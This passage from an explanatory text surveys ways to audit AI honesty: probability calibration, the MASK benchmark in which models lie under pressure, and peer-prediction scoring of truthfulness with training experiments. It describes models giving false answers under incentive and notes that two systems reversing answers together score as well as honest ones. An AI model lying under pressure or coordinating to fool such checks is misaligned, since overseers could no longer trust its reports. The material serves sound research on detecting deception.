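Word probabilities also depend on how the prompt is phrased. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's record and assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability stays at 0.60.

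That 0.60 must still be converted into the chance that the patient needs urgent care. Dixon learns the conversion from cases where the correct probability is known, and the result might be 0.51. In experiments with economic data and simulations, probabilities obtained from the models' wording did better than the numbers the same models printed. They also changed little when the prompt was reworded, though the order of the evidence still affected them.

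Despite an apparent disagreement, Dixon agrees with Wagner and Abend that the raw probability of a word should not be taken as the probability of an event. Converting one into the other can produce a good forecast, which will be enough for many users. As evidence of belief, though, the conversion has the same weakness as a probe, because it learns to match correct answers that come from outside the model. Dixon therefore does not claim to have found a model's true belief.

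### Answers under pressure

A simpler way to detect false reports is to give the system a reason to make them. In the MASK benchmark, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a language model first answers neutrally worded questions about a fact, and a consistent answer counts as its belief. The model then answers again in a situation that encourages a false answer, which counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Answers are compared with the facts only to measure accuracy, which is scored separately, so a model that repeats a mistaken belief counts as inaccurate but honest. Larger models gave more accurate answers in the neutral setting, but they were not more honest under pressure.

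An auditor could adapt this to probabilities. Suppose a program gives a group of patients an average survival probability of 0.7, then gives 0.9 after the hospital tells it that worried patients tend to cancel treatment. If that statement contains no information about survival, the two figures can't both honestly state a single, stable belief, and the auditor can see this without waiting five years for the outcomes. Language models' forecasts also change when someone rewords a question, so the auditor would need to compare the shift of 0.2 with the effect of harmless changes.

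The neutral answer might not be the belief either. A program that always states 0.7, whatever information it has, would give the same answer in both settings and pass. The auditor also has to be sure that the pressure doesn't contain evidence about the outcome. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a language model can treat anything in its prompt as relevant to its answer. If the hospital boasts of its excellent results, a higher forecast might be a reasonable response to that evidence.

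### Scoring one report by another

When neither outcomes nor a trusted judge are available, an auditor can compare several systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt *peer prediction*, a method that economists developed to obtain honest answers from people when nobody can check them. A separate model, the expert, predicts one system's answer before and after seeing another's. The second system, called the source, scores

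log P(other answer | source's answer) − log P(other answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer made the other answer easier to predict.

Suppose half of all patients live, and two systems are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The expert knows this and expects honesty, so it gives the other system's answer a probability of 0.68 if it matches the source's and 0.32 if it doesn't, instead of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, a match adds 0.31 to the source's score and a mismatch subtracts 0.45.

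| What the source does | What the other system does | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its view | Reports its view | 0.07 |
| Always says "lives" | Reports its view | −0.07 |
| Says the opposite of its view | Reports its view | −0.21 |
| Says the opposite of its view | Says the opposite of its view | 0.07 |

If the other system is honest, the source does best by being honest too. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues use extends this to any number of systems and experts. When everyone is honest, nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher reward. The theorem assumes that they all agree on how likely each combination of answers is. For systems with different views, a second theorem gives an approximate version if there are enough systems and experts and their views come from the same population.

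The last row shows the main weakness. Two systems that both reverse their answers score as well as two honest ones, because the score depends on how the answers relate to each other, not to the patients.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. The expert model that supplied the scores had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. Peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the systems it scored, probably because a weak expert has to rely more on the source's answer.

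In a test with four copies of one model, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when only one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Results were better with a smaller expert, though mixed when three copies were deceptive. The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

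The method could in principle score forecasts about 2040 today, since it needs no outcomes. But systems may share the same errors without intending to deceive. In the diamond vault example, three reporters that each give a human viewer's answer would all say that the diamond is there. A fourth that correctly reported the theft would not help predict the other three's answers, so it would probably receive the lowest score.
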